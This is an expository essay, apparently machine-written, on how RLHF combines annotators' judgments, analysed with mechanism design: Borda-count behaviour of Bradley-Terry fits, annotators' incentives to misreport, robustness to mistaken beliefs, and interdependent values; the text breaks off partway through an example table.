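# Preference aggregation for AI training that stays sound under misspecified beliefs

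## The problem: combining people's judgments into one trained model

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgments into one decision. Elections do this with ballots, and auctions do it with bids. AI developers do it when they train a single model on the judgments of many annotators, who compare a model's outputs and mark the better one. Because annotators disagree, the trained model depends on some rule for whose judgments count and how much, even if nobody chose that rule deliberately.

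Economists have long studied rules for combining people's preferences, mostly for voting and auctions, and two of their concerns also apply to AI. First, people may gain by misreporting their preferences. Second, a rule that works well under its designer's assumptions may work badly when those assumptions are misspecified, meaning that they exclude the truth, so more data of the same kind does not correct them.

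### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a developer first fine-tunes a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. That model writes several responses to each prompt, and annotators compare them. The developer fits a reward model, a function that scores any output, to these comparisons and then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well.

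Fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the log-odds of preferring output a to output b equal to the difference of their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two outputs with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and an output whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on who is choosing. The model uses one reward function r for every annotator and treats all disagreement between them as noise.

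In the last step, the developer trains the model to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, which is scaled by β and grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. At the optimum, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward. A large β leaves the model nearly where it started, while a small one puts almost all the probability on the output with the highest reward.

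*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that in practice developers run the loop repeatedly, revising the preference data and the reward model as they go. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, though *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that almost everything one can say about the role of annotators applies to those methods too.

Much of the feedback no longer comes from people. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version November 2026) reports that many new projects leave out human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. It adds that no open model has yet come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The large laboratories use both people and machines. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists public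 internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data as training material, and covers Anthropic's crowd workers in a separate section.

AI judges are cheap, but their errors tend to run in one direction, so more labels from the same judge do not average them out. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes using a small set of human labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. This method assumes that the human labels are accurate and that there is one human preference to recover. When people's preferences differ, the developer still has to combine them.

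### What the fit does with disagreement

When annotators want different things, no single reward function accounts for their answers, but the fitting procedure still returns one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if the developer samples every pair of outputs equally often, the fitted reward model ranks the outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. With three options, Borda gives two points to a voter's favourite, one to the next and none to the last, so an option gets one point for each head-to-head comparison it wins on each ballot.

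The proof is short. Write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons in which a beats b. The fit picks the rewards that make the observed comparisons most likely, and at that point nudging r(a) up or down brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every output a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), with both sums over all other outputs b.

On the right stands a's total win rate in the data, and on the left the total win rate that the reward model predicts. Add ½ to both sides for a's contest with itself, and the left side becomes one and the same increasing function of the reward for every output. So the output with the larger total win rate must have the larger reward. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small charge for extreme rewards, since an output that never lost would otherwise get an infinite one. The ordering stays the same.)

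A win rate measures how many people prefer an output but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises social welfare, taken here as the average of users' true utilities, by 1.2. But the mention wins only 20% of comparisons, so the trained chatbot learns to leave it out.

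A better fitting method cannot fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure given only comparisons can always recover the ordering by average utility, however many comparisons it gets. They also show that the Borda and average-utility orderings agree when people's differences amount to independent, reasonably well-behaved noise of the same shape for every output. Disagreement about politics, religion or who needs financial aid does not look much like such noise.

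### Three groups and a lie

Suppose three groups of annotators rank three outputs, a, b and c, and each group submits one ranking for all its members. Group 1 is 40% of the population and ranks them a, b, c. Group 2 is 35% and ranks them b, c, a. Group 3 is 25% and ranks them c, a, b.

Output a beats b in groups 1 and 3, which make up 65% of comparisons, and beats c only in group 1, which makes up 40%, so its win rates sum to 1.05. The sums for b and c are 1.10 and 0.85, so b ranks first. The Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.07 for a, 0.13 for b and −0.20 for c. If the model starts with equal probabilities for the three outputs, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would make it produce b about 65% of the time and output a about 33%. With β = 0.01, it would produce b almost every time. For simplicity, we say an output wins when it has the highest reward.

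Now suppose group 1 would like a to win and tries to hurt its rival b by swapping b and c in its report.

| Reports | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone truthful | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | b |
| Group 1 reports a, c, b | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.25 | c |
| Everyone truthful, if group 3 did not exist | 1.07 | 1.47 | 0.47 | b |
| Group 1 reports a, c, b, if group 3 did not exist | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.00 | a |
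| Group 3 reports a, c, b, the others truthful | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.60 | a |

The lie backfires, because group 1 gets its worst choice instead of its second. The lie could still have been reasonable if group 1 was wrong about who else was voting. If it had believed that group 3 did not exist, it would have estimated its own share at 53% and group 2's at 47%, and with those shares the same lie makes option a win. With group 1's swap in place, a beats c only if group 1 is more than half the population. If group 1 has the ratio between itself and group 2 right, the lie therefore looks attractive when it thinks group 3 is less than about 6% of the population, rather than the true 25%.

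With correct beliefs, group 1 has no reason to lie, because none of the other five rankings it could submit would make *a* win. If group 1 could split its vote, *a* would win by 1.05 to 1.02 with only a fifth of its members swapping *b* and *c*. Group 3 has a reason to lie even with correct beliefs. Reporting truthfully gives it *b*, its worst outcome, while moving *a* to the top of its ranking gives it *a*, its second choice.

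The Borda count is known to be a voting rule that can give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this result to annotators in RLHF, but they do not measure whether annotators act on the incentive.

### When is it best to tell the truth?

Economists have terms for the difference between group 1's temptation and group 3's. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome, here a trained model, and sometimes payments. A participant's type is their private information, which consists of their preferences and, in richer descriptions, their beliefs about others. A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is best for each participant, and versions of this condition differ in what a participant must assume about the others.

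Strategyproofness is the most demanding version, requiring that telling the truth be best for each participant whatever the others report. A mechanism is ex post incentive compatible if telling the truth is best whatever the others' types are, provided that the others report truthfully. The two conditions coincide if each person's preferences depend only on their own type and every possible report is some type's honest one. The Borda rule fails both, because group 3 gains by lying when groups 1 and 2 tell the truth.

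Bayesian incentive compatibility requires truth-telling to be best only on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others and assuming that the others are truthful. Suppose group 1 values a at 1, b at u and c at 0, and thinks that group 3 is absent with probability q and otherwise makes up its true 25%. Telling the truth leads to b in either case, for a value of u. The lie leads to a with probability q and c otherwise, for an expected value of q. So group 1 reports truthfully as long as q is no larger than u. Under the same rule, a change in q alone can turn an honest report into a lie, and the developer never sees q.

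The last version, approximate incentive compatibility, requires that no participant can gain more than a stated amount ε by misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) gives the formula that researchers use when they train auctions as neural networks. A participant's regret is the utility from the best possible lie minus the utility from the truth, and training pushes average regret towards zero. If group 3 values c at 1, a at 0.5 and b at 0, its regret in the example is 0.5, half the utility of its favourite option, so ε for the Borda rule must be at least 0.5. The paper also notes that a computer has to search for the best lie, and if the search misses it, the mechanism looks safer than it is.

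### Wilson's complaint

To guarantee Bayesian incentive compatibility, a designer has to know what participants believe. Robert Wilson, a Stanford economist who shared the 2020 Nobel prize for work on auctions, objected in 1987 to how much knowledge theorists assumed. People in a market do know the trading rules, but theorists routinely treated each trader's probability estimates about the others as common knowledge too, meaning that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on. After years of designing markets for radio spectrum and electricity, Wilson (2020) concluded in *Strategic Analysis of Auctions* that a design has to hold up under variations and cannot rely on the common knowledge that theorists assume in exploratory work.

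*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) describes an auction that shows what goes wrong. Two buyers each have a private value between 0 and 1 for an object. Half the time their values are identical, and half the time they are independent. The seller asks both buyers for their values and sells to the higher bidder at the price that bidder named. Each buyer must also accept a side bet that pays them 1 if the two reports match and costs them 1 if they differ. An honest buyer breaks even on the purchase and, on average, on the bet. A buyer who understates their value will almost certainly fail to match the other report, and losing the bet costs more than they could gain from a lower price. Both buyers therefore tell the truth, and the seller takes the entire surplus.

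The auction fails if a buyer's beliefs differ from those the designer assumed. A buyer who puts the chance of identical values at 40% instead of 50% expects to lose 0.2 on the bet, with no profit on the object to make up for it, and so stays away. Carroll notes that nobody proposed using this auction. The example shows that a theory that assumes the designer knows people's beliefs exactly will recommend mechanisms that exploit that exact knowledge.

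Economists learned from Wilson to demand detail-free mechanisms, whose rules do not use the designer's estimate of people's preferences or beliefs. Wilson's favourite was the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and the rules do not depend on how values are distributed. Wilson could prove that it does as well as a tailored mechanism only under conditions that the Nobel lecture calls "disappointingly strong", so the case for it has rested partly on its long use.

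Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, reject one possible answer to Wilson, which is to have the mechanism ask people for their beliefs as well as their preferences. They reject it because a mechanism that could handle every pattern of belief would need a language rich enough to express them all, and no one could expect real participants to use that language as intended. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, also started from Wilson's complaint but kept beliefs in the analysis, by studying mechanisms for types that can hold many different beliefs.

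Being detail-free and being strategyproof are separate properties. Suppose the higher bidder in an auction pays the other's bid or a minimum price of ½, whichever is higher. Bidding one's true value is best whatever the other bidder does, so the auction is strategyproof. But it is not detail-free, because the seller calculated the minimum from an assumed distribution of values. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is detail-free, because the developer only counts comparisons and supplies no estimate of anyone's preferences or beliefs. It is not strategyproof, because whether an annotator should answer honestly depends on who the other annotators are, so annotators still need their own assumptions about each other.

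### Three places for an error

In the three-group example, the reward model, the annotators' beliefs or the developer's estimate of the population can be wrong, and each error causes different damage.

Across the three groups, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by a clear majority. A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot reproduce this cycle, whatever rewards it assigns. The best fit predicts that b beats a 52% of the time, when the true figure is 35%, and a larger sample of perfectly honest annotators would give the same wrong answer with more confidence. The result also depends on which pairs the developer shows people. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, notes that annotation pipelines may oversample some kinds of output, which changes the voting rule implicit in the fit. In the example, even if everyone's preferences stay the same, showing the pair a and b twice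 as often as the other pairs is enough to make a win instead of b.

A mistaken belief can change the outcome by changing what people report. Group 1 thinks group 3 is missing, so it submits a false ranking, and c wins. In the developer's dataset, 65% of annotators prefer c to b, but only 25% actually do. No statistical test on those comparisons alone can distinguish the false ranking from a sincere one, because a group that really preferred c to b would have produced the same data.

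The population estimate affects the outcome through the weights. Even if everyone is honest, the outcome can be wrong when the developer's pool of annotators does not match the people who will use the model. In this example, b beats a only if group 2 makes up more than a third of the pool. Group 2 is 35% of the true population, but if it makes up only 33% of the pool, a wins. The Pell Grant chatbot has both this error and a faulty reward model. Its customers are richer than the students who most need the advice, and the reward model is not given their income.

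The same false figure can also do different harm depending on who holds it. If the developer wrongly leaves group 3 out of the pool and everyone else reports honestly, b still wins, as it would have with group 3 included. If group 1 wrongly ignores group 3 when deciding what to report, c wins. A strategyproof rule would protect against the second mistake, because group 1 would have no reason to base its report on a guess about group 3, but it would not protect against a developer recruiting the wrong people.

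## Truth-telling that does not depend on beliefs

In the three-group example, group 1 benefited from lying only if it was right that group 3 hardly existed. A developer cannot observe such beliefs, so it would help to have a rule under which honesty is best whatever people believe. Bergemann and Morris showed that in most cases such a rule has to be ex post incentive compatible, and that if annotators' preferences do not depend on what other people know, it has to be strategyproof.

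### Types that include beliefs

Bergemann and Morris use the richer description of a type, which includes a belief as well as preferences. The belief is a probability distribution over the other participants' types. Since those types include beliefs, a belief about them is also a belief about the others' beliefs, and about their beliefs about beliefs. A type space is a list of the types each participant might have.

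The example with three groups shows why these further layers matter. Suppose group 1 knows that group 3 exists but is unsure of its ranking. With probability q, group 3 ranks the outputs a, b, c, and otherwise it ranks them c, a, b. If group 1 swaps b and c in its report, the winner changes from b to a in the first case and from b to c in the second. As before, group 1 expects to gain from the lie whenever q is greater than u, the value of b to group 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

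Group 3's true ranking is c, a, b. It gains from falsely ranking a first only if group 1 is honest. If group 1 lies, group 3 does best by telling the truth, because then c wins. So group 3 has to guess what group 1 believes about group 3.

Economists usually avoid this regress by giving each set of preferences exactly one belief, calculated from a prior that everyone shares. In the example, every group 1 with the ranking a, b, c would then have the same q, and the developer would know it. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, credit John Harsanyi with the insight that assuming less common knowledge amounts to using a larger type space. They allow every type space and check which rules still work.

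### From every belief to every profile

Write θ_i for participant i's preferences, θ_−i for everybody else's, and θ for the whole profile. A rule f picks one outcome for each profile. A mechanism implements f on a type space if it has an equilibrium in which the outcome is always the one that f picks. (It may have other equilibria with worse outcomes, which this definition ignores.)

In that equilibrium, participant i can always act as someone with preferences θ_i′ would act. The outcome is then f(θ_i′, θ_−i). Since nobody gains from a deviation in equilibrium, the following must hold for every type:

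average of u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ) ≥ average of u_i(f(θ_i′, θ_−i), θ),

where u_i is i's utility and i's own belief supplies the probabilities for θ_−i. This is the Bayesian constraint. It applies even if the mechanism also collects people's beliefs, so collecting them does not help a developer whose rule names one outcome per profile.

Bergemann and Morris proved that a single-valued rule satisfies this constraint on every type space if and only if it is ex post incentive compatible.

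First, suppose the constraint holds on every type space. One of those type spaces contains a participant who is certain that the others' preferences are θ_−i. For that participant the average has only one term, so the constraint becomes

u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ) ≥ u_i(f(θ_i′, θ_−i), θ).

This is the ex post constraint at the profile θ. The same argument works for every participant, profile and lie, so the constraint holds everywhere.

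Second, if the ex post constraint holds at every profile, then multiplying each inequality by the probability that i assigns to that profile and adding them up gives the Bayesian constraint. Since the probabilities were arbitrary, this constraint holds for any belief.

The proof does not require annotators to be certain of everyone else's preferences. If annotator i puts probability 1 − δ on θ_−i, the Bayesian constraint differs from the ex post one by an amount that shrinks with δ. So if truth-telling is optimal for all nearly certain annotators, it is also optimal for fully certain ones. A developer who wants to relax the ex post condition therefore has to rule out confident beliefs altogether, but people are often confident about what others think.

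When values are private, meaning that each person's utility depends only on their own preferences, the ex post condition is equivalent to strategyproofness. The others' true preferences drop out of u_i, so θ_−i affects the inequality only through what the others report. The inequality therefore compares honesty with a lie for each possible set of reports by the others, whether or not those reports are true. An annotator judging which of two poems they like better has nearly private values.

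### When several outcomes are acceptable

The equivalence can fail when the developer would accept more than one outcome at the same profile. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, recall an example from their earlier paper in which two participants each have two possible types. The following example is similar but involves a chatbot.

A patients' organisation may want the chatbot either to recommend a treatment or to refuse. If it wants a recommendation, it values the right treatment at 1, the wrong one at −1 and a refusal at 0. If it wants a refusal, it prefers that to either recommendation. Only the manufacturer knows whether treatment A or B is right, and it profits from the wrong one. The developer will accept either recommendation when the organisation wants one, and only a refusal when it does not.

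The developer can let the organisation choose. If the organisation wants advice and thinks A is right with probability p, A is worth 2p − 1 to it and B is worth 1 − 2p. One of these is always at least 0, so the organisation has no reason to choose a refusal, and the outcome is acceptable whatever it believes.

But no ex post incentive compatible rule exists here. If the chatbot recommends whichever treatment the manufacturer reports as right, the manufacturer lies. If it always recommends A, the organisation would do better by claiming to want a refusal when B is right. Always recommending B creates the same problem when A is right, and a rule that always recommends the wrong treatment fails in both cases. Letting the organisation choose works because its choice between A and B can vary with its belief. Some voting rules similarly have equilibria that depend on people's beliefs but help them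 whatever those beliefs are.

Payments can create a similar freedom. If a rule fixes the trained model but not what each person pays, many combinations of model and payments are acceptable. Bergemann and Morris showed that the equivalence still holds if the developer can set payments without restriction. It can fail when payments must balance, since money paid to one participant must come from another.

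### When one annotator knows what others need to know

Many disagreements between annotators are about facts. A pharmacist marks an answer down because it recommends a dangerous dose. Another annotator likes the answer, but would change their mind if they knew the dose was dangerous. Economists call the annotators' values interdependent, because one person's information affects what another should want.

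Under interdependence, the ex post condition is no longer equivalent to strategyproofness, because honesty may stop being best once somebody else lies. If the pharmacist hides the danger, a colleague who finds out could reasonably want to exaggerate their own concern to compensate.

A linear model from Bergemann and Morris makes this precise. Each of I people has a signal θ_i between 0 and 1, and what person i cares about is

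θ_i + γ × (the sum of the others' signals).

Values are private when γ = 0, and everybody cares about the same total when γ = 1. In the example, the group chooses the level x of a public good, such as the strictness of a safety filter. Person i's utility is the expression above times x, minus what i pays, and the filter costs x²/2.

Let S be the sum of the others' signals and K = 1 + γ(I − 1). Total utility is highest when x is K times the sum of all signals. Suppose the developer sets x that way and charges someone who reports r the amount K(γrS + r²/2). If the others are honest, a person with signal θ_i gets

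K × [(θ_i + γS)(r + S) − γrS − r²/2].

The derivative of this with respect to r is K(θ_i − r), so the best report is r = θ_i. The others' evidence makes person i want a stricter filter, but it also increases the charge for raising x, and the two effects cancel. This holds for any γ ≥ 0.

If the others understate their signals by a total of D, the same calculation gives a best report of θ_i + γD. For example, if γ = 0.5 and a pharmacist understates a danger signal by 0.4, a colleague who knew this would overstate their own by 0.2. The mechanism is therefore ex post incentive compatible for every γ, but strategyproof only for γ = 0.

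Auctions do limit γ, because only one person gets the object. Suppose three bidders have signals 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and γ = 0.5. The object is worth 1.15 to the first, 1.00 to the second and 0.85 to the third. The auctioneer gives it to the bidder with the highest signal, who pays the highest of the others' signals plus γ times their sum, or 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. The winner gains 0.30, which is the gap between the top two signals, because the γ terms cancel again. Bidders cannot change the price by changing their own report, and they gain from winning only if their true signal is the highest.

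Any γ below 1 is enough for this auction to be efficient. The difference between two bidders' values is (1 − γ) times the difference between their signals, so the bidder with the higher signal also has the higher value. If γ were greater than 1, the object would be worth most to the bidder with the lowest signal. An efficient auction would then have to take the object away from people as their signals, and so their own values, went up. No payments can make honesty best under such a rule, because a bidder with a higher signal is always willing to pay more to imitate one with a lower signal. (Excluding unwanted equilibria takes a stricter limit, γ < 1/(I − 1).)

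The size of γ depends on how well informed each person is. Bergemann and Morris derive it for two people whose values have a shared part and a personal part, and who each see a noisy signal of the total. If both parts and the noise have the same variance, γ is 0.2. It falls to zero for someone whose signal is free of noise. For a novice with ten times that noise variance, paired with a better-informed colleague, their formula gives γ = 2, so the novice should weigh the colleague's signal twice as heavily as their own.

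### The same problem without payments

These mechanisms charge people according to what others report, so a developer who pays annotators a flat rate can't use them. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) shows how much this limits what the developer can implement.

In their example, two people choose between a safe option, worth 0 to both, and a risky one. Suppose the safe option is for a model to refuse some kind of question and the risky one is for it to answer. Answering is worth θ_i + βθ_j to person i, where θ_i is that person's own signal, θ_j is the other person's, and both lie between −1 and 1. For every β strictly between 0 and 1, the only deterministic, ex post incentive compatible rules are to always answer or always refuse.

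Suppose β = 0.5 and person 1's signal is −0.2. If person 2's signal is 0.2, answering is worth −0.1 to person 1 and 0.1 to person 2, so they disagree. If person 2's signal is 0.6, answering is worth 0.1 to person 1 and 0.5 to person 2, so both want an answer. Person 2 wants the model to answer in both cases, so if the rule chose differently between them, person 2 would always report whichever signal led to an answer. To keep person 2 truthful, the rule must therefore make the same choice in both cases, even though the two people agree only in the second.

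Similar pairs of cases link all four combinations of preferences, so the rule always makes the same choice. Even the cautious rule "answer only if both people want it" fails, because when the signals are −0.2 and 0.2, person 2 can report 0.6, and the rule will then calculate that person 1 wants an answer too.

Feng and colleagues prove a general version for any number of people and options. It applies whenever, around each point where someone is indifferent, another person's information affects that person's preference and the two people do not agree completely. Even a slight effect and a slight disagreement are enough, so the theorem also covers cases where lying gains almost nothing, which limits what one can conclude from it. For example, when β is 0.01, a rule that lets person 1 decide on their own signal alone is not ex post incentive compatible. But the most person 1 could gain by misreporting,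 after learning person 2's signal, is 0.01.

The theorem of Feng and colleagues still holds for rules that randomise between two options, but it fails with three or more. This matters here because a language model's output is random anyway. In their example, Feng and colleagues add a third option worth −1 to both people and choose it with probability (θ_1² + θ_1θ_2 + θ_2²)/11. The risky option gets probability (4 + 2θ_1 + 2θ_2)/11, and the safe one gets the rest. Under this rule, honesty is ex post best for both people.

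The bad option discourages people from overstating their signals, because doing so makes the bad option more likely as well as the risky one. The rule gets honest reports but substantially lowers people's payoffs. When both signals are 1, answering would give each person 1.5, but the model gives the response that both consider worst 27% of the time, and each person gets 0.82 on average.

*Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) gets better results by using what people know about each other. In its model, a principal wants to give a good to the person who values it most, and everybody benefits to some extent when that happens. Each person knows their own valuation and those of their neighbours in a network. Makihara proves that an efficient mechanism that works for all beliefs, in every equilibrium, exists if and only if at least two people are connected to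 everyone else. The mechanism compares those two people's reports and destroys part of the good when they disagree. If the principal cares only about honest equilibria, it is enough that nobody is isolated. For annotation, this suggests giving questions of fact to several people who can check the same evidence, though the model is about allocating a good, not training.

### Information with more than one dimension

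The linear model reduces everything an annotator knows to one number. As the economist Bikhchandani points out, this can lose information that matters. If an annotator's knowledge includes both their own taste and a fact relevant to everyone, other people care only about the fact. A low score for a medical answer could mean that the annotator disliked its tone or that the dose was wrong.

Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, proved that this extra dimension can be fatal even with payments. Their theorem has five conditions:

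- Each person's information varies continuously along at least two dimensions.
- Values are interdependent.
- Utility is transferable, so that the designer can use money to compensate people for any outcome.
- The rule is deterministic, choosing one option for each profile and not a lottery.
- The environment is generic, which excludes a negligible set of special utility functions.

Under these conditions, the only ex post incentive compatible rules are constant.

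Suppose two people share a choice between answering and refusing. With person 2's report fixed, person 1's payment can depend only on the outcome, since otherwise person 1 would pick whichever report gave the same outcome for a lower payment. So at any point where the rule switches from refusing to answering, person 1's gain from the switch must equal the change in payment, which depends only on person 2's information. The same holds with the roles reversed. Now suppose two pieces of person 1's information change in ways that offset each other, so person 1 remains indifferent. The rule is still at a switching point, so person 2 must remain indifferent too.

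If information has one dimension, the designer can generally adjust person 2's price to achieve this. With two dimensions, many states of person 2's information lie at the switching point for the same report by person 1, and one price has to work for all of them. Jehiel and colleagues show that this is possible only if one piece of information substitutes for another at the same rate for everyone, which is not true of generic preferences.

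The theorem excludes some important special cases. One is private values, and another is pure common interests, where everyone would agree if they had the same information. Bergemann and Morris also give a symmetric example with two-dimensional information in which payments work. Private goods can be another exception if people care only about what they themselves receive, but a trained model is not a private good, because everybody uses the same one.

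Judgments of text clearly meet two of the five conditions, since annotators know several relevant things and some of those things matter to others. But ordinary RLHF does not meet all five, because annotators receive no payments that depend on the outcome and a model trained with a KL penalty samples its outputs at random. The theorem of Feng and colleagues, which needs only one dimension, is closer to common practice when the question is whether a model should answer or refuse.

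Annotators also usually report much less than they know, often just which of two outputs is better. In a supplement, Jehiel and colleagues note that a weaker form of implementation may still be possible when signals have more dimensions than the available actions, because people can infer little about the information behind an action. Their example still relies on an assumption about beliefs, since it assumes that signals are uniform and independent.

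A developer could also reduce the interdependence before asking for preferences. If a fact-checker establishes that the dose is dangerous and every annotator sees the finding, the pharmacist's private knowledge no longer affects what the others should want. What remains is closer to a disagreement over private values, where strategyproof rules are at least possible. This works only as well as the fact-checking, which has its own incentive problems.

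Requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility would not fully solve the problem either. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) showed that with multidimensional signals, even Bayesian mechanisms can be efficient only in exceptional cases, such as private values or symmetry. Bikhchandani notes that this result concerns independent signals. When signals are correlated, a designer who knows the correlation has another option.

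### Payments that bet on beliefs

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how to use that tool. If people's preferences are correlated, each person can infer something about everyone else's preferences from their own, so people with different preferences hold different beliefs. The designer can offer each type of person a bet that breaks even under that type's belief and loses money under every other type's belief. Such bets exist if no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. The auction Carroll describes, with its side bet on matching values, is a simple mechanism of a similar kind.

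Suppose two annotators each prefer either blunt or gentle answers, the two preferences are equally common, and the designer knows the annotators' preferences match 80% of the time. Each annotator's report comes with a bet that pays 1 if the other annotator gives the same report and costs 4 if not. Honest annotators expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Annotators who lie expect a match only 20% of the time, so they expect 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. Honesty is therefore best as long as lying gains an annotator less than 3 in other ways, and multiplying the bet by ten would deter lies that gain up to 30. With large enough bets, the designer could make honesty a Bayesian equilibrium under almost any rule, including Borda.

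The bets stop working when the assumed 80% chance of a match is wrong. Annotators who think the chance is 70% expect to lose 0.5 even when they are honest, or 5 with the larger bet, so they may stay away, as in Carroll's auction. An annotator who prefers blunt answers but believes that only 40% of others do expects to lose 2 by reporting honestly and 1 by lying. The payments therefore push people who think they are in a minority to report what they think the majority prefers.

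The method also fails in some cases where the designer has no false beliefs. Bergemann and Morris describe a 2004 result by Zvika Neeman, who showed that the seller cannot take the whole surplus when people's beliefs do not reveal their preferences. If two annotators want different things but have the same beliefs about what others want, every bet is worth the same to both, so the designer cannot use bets to tell them apart.

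This also explains why unrestricted payments do not weaken Bergemann and Morris's equivalence. As they observe in a 2004 version of their paper, payments let the planner learn people's beliefs completely. The remaining constraints are between types with the same beliefs but different preferences. Some type spaces contain two such types who are both certain of the same profile, and the constraint between them is the ex post constraint.

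A designer can also work with partial knowledge of participants' beliefs. Makihara reports that Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta (2017) let the designer use only particular facts about beliefs on which all participants agree, such as the average signal that people with a given signal expect others to have. The designer adjusts the payments based on these facts so that people's best reports depend less on what others report. The guarantee then depends on those facts rather than on a complete description of beliefs.

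### Judging a mechanism by its worst case

Crémer and McLean's payments can earn a seller more than any strategyproof auction when the seller knows the bidders' beliefs. In *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely (2007) studied a seller who can estimate how bidders' private values are distributed but doesn't know what bidders believe about each other. This seller judges each auction by its expected revenue under the worst possible beliefs. Chung and Ely proved that, under a regularity condition, no auction does better by this standard than the best strategyproof one.

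A strategyproof auction earns the same whatever bidders believe, so it is enough to find one pattern of beliefs under which no other auction earns more. Chung and Ely's pattern gives a bidder with value v the belief that the seller would hold after learning only that this bidder's value is at least v. Take the constraint that each type must not gain by imitating the type just below it, and weight it by the probability of a value at least that high. Add these constraints to the condition that the lowest type is willing to take part. Most of the payments cancel, and what remains is an upper limit on revenue: it cannot exceed the average virtual value of the winner. A bidder's virtual value is

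v_i − (1 − F(v_i | v_−i)) / f(v_i | v_−i),

where F is the seller's estimate of the distribution of i's value given the others' values, and f is its density. The amount subtracted reflects what the seller must leave to bidders with higher values to stop them from imitating this one.

The seller would reach the limit by selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeping the object if none is positive. Regularity means that a bidder who wins under this policy would still win with a higher value, so charging winners the lowest value at which they would have won makes the policy strategyproof. Without regularity, a bidder sometimes loses the object because their value has risen. No strategyproof auction allows this, so the proof no longer works.

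When two bidders' values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is positive when v is above ½. The best auction is therefore the one described earlier with a minimum price of ½. Whatever the bidders believe, it earns about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.33 with no minimum.

Chung and Ely's argument is about revenue from selling an object, so it does not show that a developer maximising social welfare without payments should choose a strategyproof rule. It also covers a seller who does not know bidders' beliefs, but not one who misestimates their values. If values never actually exceed ½, bidders will still bid honestly in the auction with the minimum price, but the seller will earn nothing.

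## Other equilibria and coordinated misreporting

Suppose three people set the strictness of a safety filter on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer takes the median of their reports. Their ideal levels are 7, 8 and 9. Honesty is best for each of them whatever the others report, and if all three are honest the median is 8. But if all three report 2, the median is 2 and nobody can move it alone. Nobody gains by switching to the truth, so this is an equilibrium too, even though all three dislike the result. (Schemes that pay annotators for agreeing with one another have a similar weakness.)

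So far we have asked only that a mechanism have at least one equilibrium with the intended outcome. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to have that outcome. Designers usually ignore the difference because of the revelation principle. Under this principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the truthful equilibrium outcome of a direct mechanism, which asks people for their types. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proved that restricting attention to direct mechanisms is without loss to the designer in every environment only if the designer assumes that people will play the designer's favourite equilibrium.

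### Repullo's result

Redesigning the mechanism often cannot remove the bad equilibrium. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) credit Rafael Repullo (1985) with the following result for private values. Suppose the direct mechanism for a rule f has a second ex post equilibrium, in which a person with preferences θ_i reports δ_i(θ_i), so that the outcome is g(θ) = f(δ(θ)). Then every mechanism with an ex post equilibrium that yields f also has one that yields g.

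To see why, let σ_i(θ_i) be the message that person i sends in the good equilibrium of some new mechanism. Now suppose everyone instead sends σ_i(δ_i(θ_i)), the message of the type they would have claimed to be. The outcome is g(θ). The others' messages are ones that some profile of honest people would send, so i has no better message than σ_i(θ_i). But σ_i(δ_i(θ_i)) does just as well, because the two messages lead to the same outcomes as reporting θ_i and δ_i(θ_i), respectively, in the direct mechanism, where δ is an equilibrium. So nobody gains by deviating.

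In Brown and colleagues' example, a principal divides a delicate task and a perfunctory one between two workers. Each worker is either a beginner or an expert, and only that worker knows which. The principal wants to pay experts more. If only one worker is an expert, the principal wants to give that worker the delicate task, and otherwise to split both tasks between the two.

| Own report | Other's report | Salary and task | Value to a beginner | Value to an expert |
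|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Beginner | Low, half of each | 2 | 1 |
| Beginner | Expert | Low, perfunctory | 4 | 0 |
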